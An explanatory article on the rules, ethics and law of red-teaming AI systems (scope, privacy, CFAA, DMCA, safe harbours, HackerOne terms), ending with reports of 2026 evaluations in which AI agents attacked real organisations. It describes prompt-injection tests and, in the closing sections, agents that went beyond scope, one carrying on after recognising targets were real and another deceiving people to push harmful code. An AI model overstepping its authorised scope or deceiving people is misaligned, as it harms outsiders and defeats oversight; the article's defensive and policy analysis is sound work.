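A tester should attack only systems that are in scope, meaning the developer has agreed to let her test them. Suppose the email assistant can add events to a calendar run by another company. The assistant's maker can authorise attacks on the assistant but not on the calendar company's servers. The tester can set up a dummy calendar and check whether a hidden instruction makes the assistant send it a false event, but she can't test whether the real calendar would accept that event.

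A tester must avoid harming real users or disrupting the service. This is easy if the test stays inside accounts she owns, but some attacks have to be placed in public. To learn whether an assistant follows hidden text on a web page, she has to put up a page that other people's assistants might also read. She can reduce the risk by using an address that nobody would guess and an instruction that only adds a nonsense word to the summary. Denial of service is harder to test safely, because an email large enough to stall the assistant might stall it for everyone, so she should ask the developer for a separate copy of the system.

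Limiting testers to the data they need to prove a flaw can conflict with measuring how often the flaw occurs. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's disclosure policy allows only actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists. One successful attack may prove that an assistant leaks email, but the developer also needs to know how often it does, and each further success could expose another stranger's email. Testers can avoid this by planting canary tokens in their own accounts and counting how often the tokens leak.

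The researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data in 2023 couldn't plant canaries in OpenAI's data. Under a strict reading of the rule, they would have had to stop at the first real phone number, but one number wouldn't have shown that the model had memorised text on a large scale. Going further seems defensible, since the passages they counted were already on the public web. A tester planning something similar should still agree on a limit with the developer first.

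Privacy is hardest to protect when a leak test exposes a real person's data. Suppose a tester asks the assistant for the order code she planted in Ana's mailbox, and it returns a real customer's bank letter. Under the rules that Longpre and colleagues recommend, she should stop testing, report the leak immediately and delete every copy. She also shouldn't phone the customer or search for his name to check that he exists, because that would be using his data. But deleting the letter may leave her without evidence if the developer denies the leak. She can record the time, the account, her question and a description without personal details, so that the developer can find the reply in its own logs. If the developer needs the letter itself, she can send it through a secure channel and then delete her copy.

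Harmful output needs similar care even when it contains no personal data. A tester who gets instructions for a weapon should encrypt them, limit who can open the file and delete it once the developer no longer needs it. An automated test can break this rule unnoticed by sending every answer, including the instructions, to another company's model for grading. Secure storage doesn't protect a tester when producing the output is itself illegal. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain content, especially images or video, can be a crime in some places even when the purpose is red teaming.

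Finally, the tester has to report what she finds. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* lists withholding findings until somebody pays as an example of conduct that may not be in good faith. A tester can reasonably ask whether there is a reward before she writes her report. If she learns there isn't one and refuses to describe a dangerous flaw unless the company pays, she is close to extortion.

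### Terms of service, computer-misuse law and copyright law

A tester can follow all these rules and still break a contract. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of popular AI products prohibited much of the research that had exposed their flaws, including jailbreaks. A developer can respond to a breach by closing the tester's account or suing her. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended one of the paper's co-authors, an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing work.

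Their evidence that such risks discourage research comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. They acknowledge that this evidence leaves out people who were too worried to start, so it may understate the effect.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against computer misuse. It covers access without authorisation and access beyond what the owner authorised, and it allows both lawsuits and prosecutions. How it applies to a jailbreak is uncertain. The pupil who asked the maths tutor for a play had permission to type into the chat but not to get the answers, so it is hard to say whether he exceeded his authorised access or just used it in a way the school disliked.

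Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A developer might argue that its safeguards are such measures and that a jailbreak gets around them. Wilful violations for commercial gain can be crimes.

The Justice Department's 2022 policy is that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, but this doesn't stop a company from suing. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy also may not cover all AI research. Its definition refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability", which would fit the scammer's link but probably not the assistant's omission of the word "not" from a doctor's email. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne has asked the department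 to extend the policy to good-faith AI research. The department had not done so when HackerOne published its own terms in January 2026.

Researchers also asked for an exemption from Section 1201 to study bias and other flaws in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who grants these exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice, refused in October 2024. The Office concluded that the obstacles came from the companies' control of their platforms rather than from Section 1201, so an exemption wouldn't remove them. This suggests that Section 1201 isn't testers' main problem, but it doesn't settle whether a jailbreak violates the section. The next regular round of exemptions is due in 2027.

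Since 2023, Belgian law has allowed people to look for vulnerabilities in computer systems in Belgium without the owner's permission, under certain conditions. They must not intend harm or do more than necessary, and they must report to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They need the centre's agreement before they publish. The law protects researchers who meet these conditions from prosecution, which no company could promise to do. But it was written for security vulnerabilities, so the missing "not" might fall outside it too.

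### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers for two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a developer promises not to sue or threaten good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It treats their access as authorised under the CFAA, gives up claims under the DMCA and waives any terms of service that forbid the research. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and restores any it closed by mistake.

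| What could happen to the tester | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sues her | Protects her if she followed the rules | No protection |
| The developer closes her account | No protection | Protects her, or gives her an appeal |
| Another company sues her | The developer can only confirm that she acted in good faith | No protection |
| A prosecutor charges her | The developer's authorisation may help, but doesn't bind the prosecutor | No protection |

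Both commitments would cover research into any behaviour that the developer's usage policy forbids, including harmful text. In 2024 several developers already had safe harbours, but most covered only conventional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to an account. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal.

Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the developer not be the only judge of whether a tester acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta had both reserved "sole discretion" over that question, so a tester who embarrassed either company would have depended on its goodwill for protection.

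In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### HackerOne's terms for AI research

HackerOne turned part of this idea into standard wording that any company on its platform can adopt. It published the terms on January 20, 2026, as an addition to its older safe harbour for security research. A company that adopts them makes three promises about good-faith research on its own AI systems:

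- It exempts the research, to a limited extent, from terms of service that would interfere with it.
- It won't sue the researcher or report her to the authorities, even if she gets around technical protections.
- If somebody else takes legal action against her, it will make known that she acted in good faith, if she asks and it has the information.

The AI terms cover a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", while HackerOne's older *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* covers only security flaws and vulnerabilities. A tester who studies the missing "not" therefore has a much better claim to protection under the AI terms. But she should check that the company has adopted them, because HackerOne turns on the older statement by default for new programmes, while the company has to choose the AI terms. Adopting the AI terms also doesn't add any systems to the programme's scope.

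The terms are closer to a legal safe harbour than to a technical one. They waive contract clauses that would forbid a test, but they don't promise to keep accounts open or provide an appeal if software closes one. HackerOne's guidance says that the company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith and can't withdraw protection afterwards. If the sides disagree, they should look to common research practice. This guidance isn't in the statement itself, so it may be harder to rely on in a dispute.

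No company can authorise research on another company's system, and HackerOne's statement says that it doesn't bind third parties. This leaves a large gap in protection for people who test AI products, which often combine parts from several companies. If the email assistant runs on another developer's model, the assistant's maker can promise not to sue the tester, but the model's developer can still sue the tester or block the account the assistant uses to reach the model.

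GitHub's safe harbour partly addresses this. If a report affects another company, GitHub shares its content only after that company has promised in writing not to take legal action against the researcher, and it reveals her identity only with her written permission. This protects her when GitHub passes on the report, but not if the other company discovers her test on its own. GitHub also keeps the sole right to decide whether she broke the rules accidentally or in good faith.

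### Why developers are cautious

Developers worry that attackers will pose as researchers. When someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the company can't tell from the request whether he wants to test the safeguards or use the instructions. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to keep an account open, criminals would make the same claim.

Longpre and colleagues have a good reply for the legal safe harbour. Protection depends on what the person did, which a court can examine afterwards, rather than what he called himself. A criminal who uses the instructions or sells the jailbreak has broken the rules and gets no protection. The terms of service probably didn't deter him anyway, so removing the threat of a lawsuit mainly changes the behaviour of honest researchers.

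This reply is weaker for the technical safe harbour, because investigating later can't undo the release of dangerous instructions. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profits check researchers in advance. Each organisation would get its own access keys to the model and be responsible for any misuse through them. Some universities might refuse that responsibility, and developers could choose only friendly partners. Alternatively, developers could review suspensions afterwards through an open appeals process, preferably with independent reviewers.

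A developer could also keep its filters on but promise not to ban researchers who trigger them. The filters would still block many dangerous answers, and an honest tester who triggered them 50 times would keep the account she needs for her other work. If she needed to test the model without the filters, she would have to apply for special access.

Stanford HAI, a university research institute, gives a less respectable reason for the restrictions: companies fear exposing flaws in their products. That fear would explain why some resist even a legal safe harbour, which would do very little to help attackers.

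### Tests that reached real organisations in 2026

These rules assume that a person decides what to attack. That assumption failed in several tests in 2026, when AI agents that were supposed to attack fictional targets attacked real ones.

The break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, was the first to become public, Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face was outside the test's scope and learned of the attack before OpenAI could warn it. According to OpenAI's later technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

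Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in response to the news. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April. All involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers.

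The models had to find a hidden piece of information on another machine in an invented network. Anthropic told them in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected. The prompt also set no limits on where to look. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's network.

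Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It found the three incidents on July 24 and notified Irregular and the organisations on July 27. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on July 30. Anthropic had also told the website that distributed the harmful software, but it didn't say in the account whether anyone warned the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the software.

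The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer internal model eventually stopped. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may behave better, but three incidents involving different tasks can't establish that.

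The fault in Irregular's environment affected other developers too. On August 4 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website with the same name as an invented target, as Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. The next day Meta said one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside company's service. Meta learned of this from Irregular and did not name the model or the company. Irregular said it was preparing a paper on containing advanced models during tests.

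The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. These were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The rates aren't a fair comparison of the two models, because some agents used accounts and files that earlier agents had left online.

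In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and deceived people in the attempt. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub what had happened, and GitHub helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI contacted other affected people itself.

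Nobody had told these agents to use the internet only for downloads or to avoid deceiving people. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI and Anthropic both changed how they test:

- AISI now requires a reason for each grant of internet access, and is adding finer controls on what agents can reach.
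- It is introducing monitoring that can block an action outside the scope while a test is running. Anthropic is expanding its own continuous monitoring of test records.
- AISI will check that the intended solution to each task works.
- Anthropic will examine its outside testing companies more rigorously, and says that clearer prompts about scope would probably have prevented its incidents.

### Who answers when the tool leaves the agreed scope

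A safe harbour gives testers little protection when a testing tool attacks an outsider. Suppose a tester uses an agent to look for flaws in the email assistant, and the agent follows a link in a message and breaks into a supplier's website. The supplier isn't bound by the assistant maker's promise not to sue her. Even GitHub's safe harbour, which protects testers who accidentally violate its bug bounty rules, probably wouldn't cover agents that used GitHub to attack somebody else's project.

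If an agent leaves its authorised scope, the tester's legal position would depend partly on what she intended. The CFAA's main ban on unauthorised access covers intentional access, and it isn't clear how a court would apply this when software chose the target. A tester who reasonably believed that the agent had no internet connection has a better defence than one who gave it unrestricted internet access. Either could still be sued for carelessness. The definition of good faith draws a similar distinction, because it depends on whether she designed the test to avoid harm. After the incidents of July 2026, a tester can hardly claim that she had no reason to expect an agent to leave its scope.

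When several companies run a test together, each can blame another for what goes wrong. Meta's spokesperson attributed its incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although it had also used Irregular and the same fault was involved. Neither statement settles who would pay for the damage.

The fairest arrangement would make the organisation that started the run answer to the people harmed, and let it recover costs from its contractor afterwards. A supplier whose database was stolen can't see the contract between a developer and a testing company, and shouldn't have to work out which of them made the mistake. If the contractor started the run, it should warn the supplier directly, as well as telling its client. The contract should say in advance who watches the agent, who can stop it and who contacts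 outsiders.

The same reasoning applies to an independent tester who runs her own agent. She chose to start it, so she shouldn't be excused on the grounds that the agent did it. HackerOne has begun to set rules of conduct for autonomous tools, and pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), from a maker of such a tool, accepts that finding a bug is no longer enough if the tool breaks those rules.

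A tester can prevent most of these problems by limiting what the agent can reach instead of relying on instructions in the prompt. Anthropic incorrectly wrote in its prompt that there was no internet access, which made real systems look like part of the exercise. A list of permitted websites is safer, but it has to limit actions as well as addresses. AISI's agents needed to download tools, which programmers often get from GitHub, but the agents also contacted real people there. A rule that let them download files from GitHub but not post there would have prevented this contact while still letting them get tools.
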